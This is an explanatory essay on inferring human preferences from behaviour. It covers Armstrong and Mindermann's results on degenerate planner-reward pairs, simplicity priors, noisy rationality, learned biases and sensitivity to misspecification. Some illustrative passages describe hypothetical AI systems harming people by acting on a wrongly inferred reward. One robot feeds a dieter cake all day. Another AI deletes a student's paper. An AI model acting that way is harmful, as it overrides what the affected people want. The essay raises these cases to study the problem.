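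Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this is not surprising when the observer assumes nothing about the planner. Observers usually get around no-free-lunch results by giving simpler hypotheses more weight, but their main claim is that this weighting doesn't work here. A reviewer of their submission thought the regret theorem added little to the earlier theorem and urged them to concentrate on simplicity.

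### Three degenerate pairs

The following planner-reward pairs all reproduce the dieter's behaviour exactly, but say nothing useful about what the dieter wants.

| Pair | Reward function | Planner | Explanation of the dieter's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Follows π whatever the reward is | The dieter wants nothing and just behaves this way |
| Greedy | 1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | The dieter wants salad at lunch and cake on exactly the evenings when they eat it |
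| Contrary | −1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | The dieter hates everything they do and always makes the worst choice |

A robot that adopted the indifferent pair's reward would have no reason to do anything. With the greedy pair's reward, it would make sure the dieter kept eating cake. With the contrary pair's reward, it would try to stop everything the dieter does, including eating salad.

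All three pairs are easy to construct from any other fitting pair. Suppose someone has the shortest program that outputs a fitting planner and reward. They can run it and apply the planner to the reward to get the policy π. For the indifferent pair, they add a planner that ignores its input and returns π, and a reward of zero. For the greedy pair, they add a reward function that returns 1 if an action matches π and 0 if it doesn't, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward, which takes only a short loop in most programming languages. For the contrary pair, they add two minus signs to the greedy pair. These added instructions are the same however complicated the person's behaviour is.

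Let c be the largest number of bits that any of these conversions can add. Each degenerate pair is then at most c bits longer than the shortest fitting pair, and it can't be shorter because it also fits. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 7. They call a language reasonable if its c is low, which excludes contrived languages such as one where a single 0 encodes the true planner and reward.

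Proposition 8 concerns the opposite of a reward. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats a reward R the way p would treat −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so if (p, R) fits, then (−p, −R) does too. Reversing the signs adds at most c bits, and reversing them again restores the original pair, so the two lengths differ by at most c in either direction. If the true account is that the dieter wants to lose weight but has weak moments, the reversed account is that the dieter wants to gain weight and is bad at it. They keep choosing salad and passing the bakery by mistake, and only in the evening do they get what they want. A robot that believed this would feed them cake all day.

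### Charging for running time

The greedy pair looks inefficient because its planner computes the reward of every available action, and each computation runs the policy once. With ten actions, the policy runs ten times. Levin's measure Kt adds one bit for each doubling of the running time, so this adds only about 3.3 bits. But Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a measure that adds the running time itself to the program's length, and under that measure a tenfold increase could be a large penalty.

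The indifferent pair doesn't have this problem, because its planner doesn't use the reward and runs the policy only once. For the greedy pair, the paper's solution is to let the planner read the program that computes the reward. If the program has the form "run π and check whether the action matches", the planner runs π once and returns the result. Otherwise it searches through the actions as usual. This planner gives the same output as the greedy one for every reward, but on the dieter's reward it takes hardly any longer than the policy. The same change works for the contrary pair, although the paper only sketches the proof.

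Limiting the length of the planner or the reward separately doesn't help either, because the indifferent pair has the shortest possible reward and the greedy pair has a very short planner. Requiring the two parts to have similar lengths would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a hybrid that uses the indifferent pair on weekdays and the greedy pair at weekends. Such hybrids can split the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion, depending on how they divide up the situations. Armstrong and Mindermann add that most proposals of this kind come from a wish to avoid their result rather than from an understanding of how people plan.

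### The conjecture

These results show that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length. They don't show whether the same is true of the reasonable pair, the one people would accept as a fair account of the dieter's goal and failings. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't. They can't prove this, because nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable", and a good definition would probably solve the whole problem. They offer three arguments instead.

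Human irrationality is more complicated than it seems. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues (2004), the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person has to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judging whether someone is being irrational may be very hard to write down as a program even though it feels easy, as is the case with recognising a face or holding a conversation.

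Another argument is that judgements of rationality depend on who makes them. American and Indian participants in a 1984 study by Miller explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which common answers conflict with standard decision theory. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of survey questions can also change how people describe their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a reasonable pair contains a lot of information that isn't in the policy, including information about the culture and history of whoever drew it up.

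They also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a way to derive people's preferences from their behaviour. The theory of revealed preference in economics has an explicit method, but it assumes that people are rational, and the dieter who fails to lose weight may not have wanted to fail.

### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

Under the opposite view, the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, the reasonable pair is the shortest way to generate the person's policy, and the degenerate pairs are short only because they contain the reasonable one. The shortest program for "do what the dieter does" would specify what the dieter wants and how they fall short of it, then compute the behaviour from those. The indifferent pair would need all of that plus the planner that ignores its input, so a search in order of length would find the reasonable pair first.

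Both views are consistent with Propositions 7 and 8, as the invented lengths below show. In the middle column, the reasonable pair is the shortest way to generate the policy. In the right-hand column, a 9,000-bit program generates the policy without separating goals from failings, and specifying the reasonable pair takes another 1,000 bits.

| Pair | Length under the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis | Length under the conjecture |
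|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| Reasonable with signs reversed | 10,010 bits | 10,010 bits |
| Indifferent | 10,020 bits | 9,020 bits |
| Greedy | 10,025 bits | 9,025 bits |
| Contrary | 10,030 bits | 9,030 bits |

The argument from complicated biases doesn't favour either column, because every fitting pair has to reproduce the policy, including the effect of social security numbers on chocolate prices. The degenerate pairs must therefore encode that effect too. The argument shows that all fitting pairs are long, but the conjecture requires the reasonable pair to be longer than the others.

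The long history of failure to find a short description is also weak evidence that none exists. A short description can exist without anyone being able to find it, as with a pseudorandom string whose seed is secret. Physicists haven't found a complete theory of physics, but hardly anyone infers that the laws of nature must have a long description.

The remaining argument, about extra information, is the hardest to assess. The reasonable pair determines a list of how far the dieter falls short of the best choice in every situation, with the cake as a mistake and the salad as a success. The degenerate pairs also determine such a list, but a trivial one. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs, the dieter never makes a mistake, and under the contrary pair, every action has a regret of one point. It seems that a program that can produce both the dieter's behaviour and a long, detailed list of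 mistakes ought to be longer than one that produces only the behaviour.

But a program can contain more information than its output and still be the shortest program for that output. "Start at 1 and keep doubling, a thousand times" is the shortest way to write a certain list of numbers, although it also tells us how to continue the list. A standard result about Kolmogorov complexity makes the point exact. Because the policy follows from the pair,

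K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*)

up to a constant, where π* is the shortest program for the policy. The last term is the number of bits needed to specify the pair for someone who already has that program. Under the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, it is small, because π* already has one part for the goal and another for the failings, and it takes only a few bits to point to them. Under the conjecture, it is large.

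In the submitted version of the paper, Armstrong and Mindermann explicitly assumed that the list of mistakes is complex even for someone who knows the policy. The reviewer who had criticised the regret theorem called this a strong, unjustified assumption, but found their explanation convincing after reading their response.

The disagreements between cultures count in favour of the conjecture. If people draw up a thousand different lists of mistakes for the same behaviour, it takes about ten bits to specify one list, and at most a few of the corresponding pairs can be close to the minimum length. A supporter of the hypothesis can reply that the shortest pair is correct and that everyone else has misjudged the dieter. But then "reasonable" no longer means what people would accept, and we would need another reason to believe that the shortest pair describes what the dieter wants.

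We might also doubt that the correct pair is the shortest when many others have nearly the same length. If there are N such pairs and brevity has nothing to do with correctness, the chance is only 1 in N. This is less worrying for pairs built by adding something to the correct one, because they are always longer. For example, there is a hybrid for every way of dividing up the situations, such as into weekdays and weekends. But if each hybrid is longer than the original by 20 bits plus the description of its division, the Kraft inequality keeps their combined weight below a millionth of the original's. Pairs that are not built from the correct one need not be longer than it.

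A more serious difficulty for the hypothesis is that the shortest program for a person's behaviour may contain no reward function. Behaviour comes from a brain with many interacting parts, and few people expect one of those parts to be a goal and the rest to be the means of achieving it. A short program might describe how the brain develops and learns. Someone would then have to decide which components count as the dieter's wants and which as limitations that a helpful robot should correct, and the program's length wouldn't settle that. Choosing by length alone could even select an absurd program that simulates a simple universe until a written record of the dieter's behaviour appears in it. Penalising long running times would probably exclude that program, but it wouldn't separate the dieter's wants from the limitations.

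### The generous donor

People seem to use something like Occam's razor to judge each other's motives. Suppose a man says he wants to help the poor, but gives little, gives only when others are watching, and chooses charities that achieve almost nothing. He may want to help, and have separate reasons for the small amounts, the publicity and the poor choice of charities. Or he may want other people, and himself, to believe that he cares. Both explanations fit what he does, but the second doesn't need the separate reasons. Many of us would conclude that he doesn't really care, and would say we prefer that explanation because it is simpler.

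The example shows that the shortest explanation can be plausible, but it is less clear that it identifies the man's true goal, in the sense of what he wants or would endorse. If he were dismayed to learn that his donations were useless, we might decide that he had cared all along and had never thought about it properly. The dieter's case is similar, since "wants cake and likes to appear disciplined" may be shorter than "wants to lose weight" with an account of every lapse. An observer with a simplicity prior would also be far too certain. If the separate reasons take 40 bits to write, the observer would put the odds that the man is a hypocrite at about a trillion to one without asking him.

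### Laws of physics and initial conditions

If the argument against inferring preferences is sound, a similar one seems to apply to physics. Physicists explain everything that happens, E, by laws L and initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. One degenerate alternative has no initial conditions and a single law, "E happens". Another has E as its initial condition and laws that do nothing. Both can generate E from the shortest ordinary explanation, so they are only slightly longer than that explanation. The true laws are also complicated and contain information that isn't in E, and nobody has found all of them. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that Occam's razor is useless for finding the laws of physics.

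*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, gives a reason to treat preferences differently from physical theories. Its example is a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour general relativity over this theory, so evidence can't change the odds between them. This doesn't matter to a physicist, who can use either theory to make the same predictions. But it matters a great deal for preferences, because a robot that acts on a reward function may do the opposite of one that acts on its negative, even though both functions predict the same behaviour from the person. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a related contrast with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. Predicting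 people's behaviour well isn't enough if the aim is to satisfy their preferences.

But physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had been different, such as whether posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have led to a launch. Under the single law "E happens", changing the initial conditions changes nothing, which implies that posting the codes would have been harmless. A physicist who relied on the degenerate pair could therefore be as badly wrong as the robot.

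We could ask such questions without separating laws from initial conditions by giving a good predictor the history of the world up to some date, adding a report that someone has just posted the codes, and asking what comes next. But this works only if the predictor's answer matches what would follow under the true laws, even though the event never occurred. A program that merely recites E has no way to work that out.

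A better answer is that the world contains much more evidence about its laws than a person's behaviour contains about their planner. The laws of physics turn each state of the world into the next, so every moment shows what they do with a new input, and experimenters can set up more examples. New events can also rule out a proposed law that only lists past events. A planner's input is a whole reward function, and the dieter has only one, so we never see what the same weaknesses would lead to in someone with the opposite goal. New events wouldn't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the entire policy.

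This also explains why double negation is harmless in physics. If someone reverses all the quantities in a theory and adds a rule that reverses them back, the result is slightly longer but makes the same predictions. Reversing both a planner and its reward also leaves the predictions unchanged, but the robot then uses the reversed reward without the planner that would have reversed it back.

### When a few bits matter

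Armstrong and Mindermann call two pairs comparable if their lengths differ by at most c bits. Under a prior proportional to 2^(−length), a difference of 20 bits makes the shorter pair about a million times as probable, even if the programs are around 10,000 bits long, and nothing the person does can change those odds. So showing that two pairs are comparable doesn't show that a Bayesian observer couldn't choose between them.

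The reviewer quoted above had a similar worry. In the submitted version, the theorem showed that the degenerate pairs were among the N simplest pairs, where N grew exponentially with the constant. The result meant little if the constant was large, so the reviewer asked for an upper bound. In the published version, a language counts as reasonable if its c is one "that we feel is intuitively low enough".

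The strength of the result depends on c. If c is 3, the reasonable pair can be at most eight times as probable as each of the three degenerate pairs and as its own reversal. Those four together are then at least half as probable as the reasonable pair, so its probability can't exceed two thirds, and the observer remains in doubt even if the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true. If c is 20, the same calculation allows the reasonable pair a probability of more than 99.999%, so the observer can be almost certain of the right answer.

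This is the best outcome for the reasonable pair. Proposition 7 shows that it can be at most c bits shorter than each degenerate pair, but there is no limit on how much longer it can be. Under the conjecture, in the right-hand column of the table, it is 980 bits longer than the indifferent pair, and its probability is less than 1 in 10²⁹⁴. So even a small failure of the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis would make the observer confident of a wrong answer, and nothing in the person's behaviour would reveal the mistake.

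The reversed pair is a problem under either view, because c is only the maximum number of bits that reversing the signs can add. In the table it added ten bits, which would give odds of about a thousand to one in favour of the reasonable pair, but it may well add none. If a language has equally short commands for the highest and the lowest value, a planner that looks for the lowest is as short as one that looks for the highest. "Weight gained" is also as short as "weight lost". The dieter who wants to lose weight and sometimes fails then has the same description length as the dieter who wants to gain weight and usually fails, so a simplicity prior gives them equal probability.

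Neither the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis nor the conjecture has been proved, so it remains possible that the shortest pair for some real person is the reasonable one. But an observer who relied on this would need to know that the person's shortest description divides into a goal and a set of failings, and that success has a shorter description than failure in the language used. Armstrong and Mindermann instead propose adding normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as rational or wanted that can't be inferred from behaviour. People evidently share some of these already, since they often agree about when a dieting friend is making a mistake. One is that people usually do better at getting what they want than at avoiding it, which would be enough to reject the account on which the dieter eats salad by mistake.

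## Evidence and assumptions that can replace simplicity

An observer who can't rely on simplicity to tell what a person wants has to assume something about how people turn goals into actions, or look for evidence besides the actions. Observing more behaviour of the same kind won't help, because for any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy.

### Noisy rationality

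The most common assumption is that people take an action more often the better it serves their goals. In its standard form, noisy rationality, the probability that a person in state s takes action a is

P(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a))

As in Bayesian IRL, Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect, and β measures how reliably they choose well. With β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always take the best action.

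This assumption excludes the indifferent and contrary planners from the previous section. It also handles random slips well. Suppose someone who wants to lose weight eats cake on one evening in ten. With β = 1, this means they value an evening without cake ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units more than an evening with it. The observer compares this with the opposite hypothesis, that they value the cake 2.2 units more. Each evening without cake multiplies the odds that the person wants to lose weight by nine, and each evening with cake divides them by nine. Ten evenings with one slip therefore multiply the odds by 9⁸, or about 43 million.

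The dieter from the previous section eats cake on nine evenings out of ten, so the same calculation gives odds of 43 million to one that they want the cake. After 20 evenings at the same rate, the odds are nearly two quadrillion to one.

Misjudging the amount of noise does much less harm. If the true β is 1 and the observer assumes 2, their estimate of every difference in reward will be half the true size, but they will still get the order of the person's preferences right. Villin and colleagues make the same point about their method, though it doesn't cover experts who never act at random.

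### Naming the bias

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model habits like the dieter's by building specific weaknesses into the planner. One is false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. Another is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1 and one-day steps, $110 tomorrow counts for $55, so a person prefers $100 now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these count for $3.44 and $3.23. When the 30th day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. A sophisticated planner foresees such changes of mind, unlike a naive one.

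In their main example, Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Another branch of the shop is closer to her starting point, so she probably didn't set out to get a doughnut. Some invented numbers show how naive planning explains her walk. Suppose a doughnut gives her 10 units of reward at once and takes away 8 one step later, while a meal at the café gives her 10 one step after she arrives. The closer branch is three steps from the start. The one she enters is four steps from the start, on the way to the café, which is two steps further on.

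| Where Alice is | Value of the nearest doughnut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.9 | 10/8 = 1.25 |
| At the door of the second branch | 10 − 8/2 = 6 | 10/4 = 2.5 |

Without discounting, the doughnut is worth 2 and the café meal 10, but Alice still ends up with the doughnut. She would take the same walk if the meal were worth anything between 7.2 and 24. Below 7.2 she would go to the closer branch, and above 24 she would resist temptation. A sophisticated planner with the same preferences would take a longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

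Evans and colleagues put uniform priors on the agent's preferences, beliefs, discount rate and noise, then used Bayes' rule to infer them jointly. In one test, an agent ended up at the doughnut shop twice and took the longer route to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, while a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. When 50 people judged the same three walks, 54% said the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this doesn't rule out an even split.

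Their other experiments give better support. They showed Alice's walk or the longer route to 120 people who had already seen the agent go to the café twice. These people gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. Another 71 people, who knew nothing about the agent's preferences, wrote their own explanations. They and the model agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation, with false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation.

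This last result depends partly on a form of simplicity. Temptation explains Alice's walk only if the value of the café falls within a narrow range. Under a uniform prior, most values lie outside that range, so the explanation gets a low probability on average. Bayes' rule therefore penalises explanations that need fine-tuning, even if their length in bits is never measured.

The agents in these experiments are fictional, so the experiments can test whether the model agrees with people but not whether either is right. Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard is a priority.

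Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work. But an AI system that assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and might try to help by deleting the paper so that the student can write it again.

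An apparent bias may also be the result of missing data. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that doctors often know things that aren't recorded, which can make good decisions look bad. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions appear optimal. This is also a preference for simplicity, but it applies to the missing information rather than the goal.

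Recent work accounts for more human limitations. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) includes limits on attention, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) covers people who are still learning, whose policy changes over time.

A known bias can even make a goal easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so their path reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can learn more from their path.

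### Learning the planner from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself, using a neural network that takes a maze and a reward function and returns a policy. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar mazes, and they kept the network simple by penalising large weights. These constraints still don't rule out that the person is minimising the opposite reward, so Shah and colleagues tested two additional assumptions. In one version, the observer knows the true rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 mazes and can learn the planner from those. In the other, the observer knows none of the rewards but assumes that people are close to optimal. For this version, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour.

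They tested these methods on twelve kinds of simulated people: an optimal one, five with different biases, and a noisy version of each of these six. The reward scores in this table show how much of the maximum reward an agent would earn by planning optimally with the inferred reward. The last column shows how often each method predicted an optimal person's actions after the walls had moved.

| Method | Reward, average of all twelve | Reward, optimal person | Actions predicted, optimal person |
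|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network trained on noisy rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planning program instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

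Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the person was either optimal or noisily rational. Shah and colleagues considered this gain small compared with the loss from using a network, since an exact program got 98.1% for the optimal person. But that program got only 8.7% for the noisy version of the same person, so its precision helped only when its assumptions were nearly right.

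The version that started from scratch was the best at predicting the optimal person's actions and nearly the worst at inferring their reward. (Many situations have several equally good actions, which keeps all the prediction scores low.) Its reward score was 2.6% for each of the twelve people, which suggests that the planner contained all the information about their behaviour and the reward contained none, much like the indifferent pair. The method still penalized large weights and assumed a single planner for all mazes, and lacked only the starting point near optimality. A penalty on weights is a crude substitute for program length, but in this experiment a preference for simple planners clearly wasn't enough.

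### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Any practical model of a person will contain errors. If a small error in the model could produce a large error in the inferred reward, even decades of progress in psychology might not make the inference safe.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that this can happen when actions are continuous, such as how far to push a lever. Suppose people with an unusual goal have a habit that makes them a billion times as likely as they would otherwise be to push the lever into one strip a trillionth of its range wide. They still push it there only about once in a thousand tries, so a model without the habit describes them almost perfectly. But if the only recorded push lands in that strip, an observer who doesn't know about the habit will miss overwhelming evidence for the unusual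 goal.

Hong and colleagues regard such cases as contrived, because the habit has to match the recorded actions exactly. They also prove a more encouraging result for policies that are strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, this means that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less inclined to choose it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate has become better. If c measures how strongly the condition holds, then

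expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and assumed policies, averaged over the situations the person meets. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward.

The guarantee can be loose. Hong and colleagues also give an upper bound on the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, a true factor of 0.89 and an assumed factor of 0.9, the bound is about 7.3. For comparison, the divergence between a policy that always takes the same action and one that chooses among the four at random is only 1.4.

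Their experiments gave much better results than this limit suggests. In simple grids, simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping or cared too little about the future, and small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The estimate of where they wanted to land improved steadily as the assumed model moved from a near-optimal player towards one trained on these recordings.

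Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two rewards as 0 if both rank all policies in the same order and 1 if the orders are opposite. They prove that if a model's policies change smoothly with the reward, as they do under noisy rationality, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can be arbitrarily close to 1, however small the error in the observed policy.

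When someone hardly cares which of two things they get, a small error can reverse the preference we infer. Noisy rationality with β = 1 predicts that a person who values tea 0.004 units more than coffee will choose tea 50.1% of the time, and that a person who values coffee more by the same amount will choose tea 49.9% of the time. An error of 0.2 percentage points is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference. Considering only rewards of a certain overall size doesn't help, because potential shaping can make up nearly all of that size without affecting any choice.

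Skalse and Abate also criticise the earlier paper. It assumes that only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. It measures the distance between rewards by the difference between their numerical values, so two tiny rewards with opposite signs count as close. It also leaves open how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues had already acknowledged most of this and given a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails.

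The two papers are compatible because they consider different sets of possible rewards. In Hong and colleagues' grids, the only unknown was the value of a distant goal compared with a closer stopping point worth 1. Suppose the goal is four steps further away and a person with a discount factor of 0.89 is indifferent between the two. The goal must then be worth 1/0.89⁴ ≈ 1.59. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will infer 1/0.9⁴ ≈ 1.52, a small error. But if the reward could be any function, the observer might choose a heavily shaped one that fails under the true discount factor, as in the orchard gate example.

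Skalse and Abate suggest that using prior knowledge to restrict the set of possible rewards, for example to those built from a few features, might avoid some of their negative results. Simplicity could then make the inference more stable, but only if the true reward belongs to the restricted set. Villin and colleagues restrict the person's mistakes instead. They assume that a person who makes mistakes acts like a noisily rational person with a slightly different reward, and they show that the learned reward then transfers about as well as the person's own behaviour. This assumption would cover someone who slightly misunderstands a task, but not the dieter, whose behaviour fits a reward nearly opposite to the true one.

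### Asking people what they want

We can ask people about their goals as well as observe their behaviour, and Lazzati and Metelli describe how to combine the two. Each demonstration, comparison between two outcomes or statement such as "this is worth 80% of that" rules out some rewards, and the observer keeps only the rewards that are consistent with all of the feedback. In the old orchard, where every red apple was sweet, years of observation left open whether someone was after redness or sweetness. The statement "I'd rather have a sweet green apple than a sour red one" would show that sweetness mattered more to them.

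People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so researchers usually model comparisons as noisy too. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone says they prefer the first of two outcomes, with total rewards G₁ and G₂, is

exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂))

This applies noisy rationality to answers. If the dieter says on four occasions out of five that they prefer an evening without cake, the model implies that they value it ln 4 ≈ 1.4 units more than an evening with cake, while their behaviour implies that they value it 2.2 units less. No reward satisfies both constraints. The contradiction shows that the model of their answers, the model of their behaviour, or both must be wrong, which neither the eating nor the answers could show alone.

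It doesn't show which of them is wrong. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, a policy covers everything a person does, so speech is also behaviour that someone has to interpret. Suppose 90% of people who want to lose weight say so. If only 5% of people who just want cake say the same, perhaps to appear disciplined, the statement multiplies the odds that the speaker wants to lose weight by 18. If 60% of them say it, the statement multiplies those odds by only 1.5. As with the share of weak-willed people in the previous section, we can't work out these percentages from behaviour alone.

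Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that we can't simply adopt people's own assessment of how rational they are. People have blind spots about their biases, and their assessments can change with their history and the framing of the question. A dieter might tell a doctor that the cake was a lapse and tell a friend that it was a well-earned treat. What people say can still be useful, but using it requires a further assumption, such as that people usually mean what they say when they have no reason to mislead.

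A robot can also choose what to ask. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) proposes correcting a robot's mistaken reward through targeted explanations. When several rewards still fit and no further feedback is available, Lazzati and Metelli recommend choosing the action whose worst-case loss is smallest. Suppose a robot must bring someone two apples, doesn't know whether the person wants red or sweet ones, and can find only sour red and sweet green ones. By this rule, it should bring one of each, because then only one apple can be wrong, whereas two of the same kind could both be wrong.

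This method doesn't require anyone to decide which goal is the true one. But considering the worst case gives equal importance to every goal that fits the evidence, including a wish for red apples until the end of next year and green ones after that. Someone has to exclude such goals first, and preferring short descriptions in ordinary vocabulary is a reasonable way to do it.

### Looking inside the agent

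Two people can act the same way for different reasons, and the difference may be visible in how they reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds both of the remaining tens, which is one of the 990 pairs of cards he could have, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call (match his bet and compare hands) or fold (give up the hand).

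Alice calls. She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. Either goal could explain her call, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe two programs Alice might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. The other estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The cards suggest she will almost certainly win, while Bob's confidence suggests she will probably lose, so both programs call. Someone who could read the code would conclude that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob.

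This conclusion depends on the names of the variables. The second program contains a number labelled as Alice's chance of winning. If that number represented Bob's chance of winning instead, calling when it is low would make money. A brain doesn't come with labels, so we would have to work out what its internal symbols refer to, which is known as the symbol-grounding problem.

An observer could get some evidence about what the number represents by changing Bob's behaviour and checking whether the number rises or falls. If it falls as Bob becomes more confident, it is more likely to represent Alice's chance of winning than Bob's. But this assumes that Alice reads confidence as a sign of strong cards. If she thinks Bob is bluffing, the same number could represent his chance of winning. Simplicity doesn't help the observer decide, because "Alice's chance" and "Bob's chance" are equally short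 labels.

We could also watch Alice in other games, for example when she already knows Bob's cards. If she calls with a losing hand, she probably isn't trying to make money. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but add that judging other people this way already involves many normative assumptions.

Engineers can get this kind of evidence more easily from machines, because they can inspect and rerun the programs, but a machine's beliefs may be as uncertain as its goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an AI system with an unknown world model might take in a new situation. It considers any world model that fits the system's past behaviour, without trying to identify the correct one.

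### Goals and mechanisms

All of these methods assume that the system has a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses simplicity to test that assumption. It compares describing a system as a device, which follows a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs, with describing it as an agent, which takes actions that serve a goal. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which chooses moves in the board game Go, is easier to describe as an agent, because the goal of winning is simpler to state than the huge list of numbers that makes up its mechanism.

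The comparison uses Bayes' rule. Let D be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all possible devices, and let A be the same average over all possible goals. If both kinds of description are equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

In the most general version, each device has a weight of 2^(−length), and goals can be weighted similarly. Agents are nearly rational by definition, because they take the best action for their goal with probability 1 − ε and another action otherwise.

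Orseau and colleagues tested a smaller version on a triangle that moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. The only possible goals were to reach one of the balloons. A device could respond only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. The table shows −ln D and −ln A, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
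| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for magenta, then goes to green | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A difference of x gives odds of eˣ to one, so the direct path to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The inefficient path to the blue balloon is even stronger evidence of an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach without aiming for it.

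The results depend on which goals and devices the observer considers. In the fifth row, the agent is allowed to change its goal. If it had to keep the same goal, its score would be 92.1 and the device would win easily. Avoiding walls, which might seem to be the wall-follower's goal, wasn't one of the four goals considered, so the experiment didn't test it.

With a broader range of goals, the greedy pair from the previous section becomes a problem because it can describe any device as an agent that wants to do exactly what it does. Orseau and colleagues notice a related difficulty when they penalize devices for running time but don't penalize agents for planning, since everything may then look like an agent. They suggest counting the length of each goal twice to compensate, but only as an example.

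A high score as an agent also doesn't show that anything inside the system represents the goal. AlphaGo's policy network can play well without searching through future moves, and "it wants to win" is a good short description with or without that search. As Alice's two programs show, anyone who wants to know which goal drives a system's choices may have to look at how it computes them, even when a short description predicts them very well.

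## Whether human values have a short description

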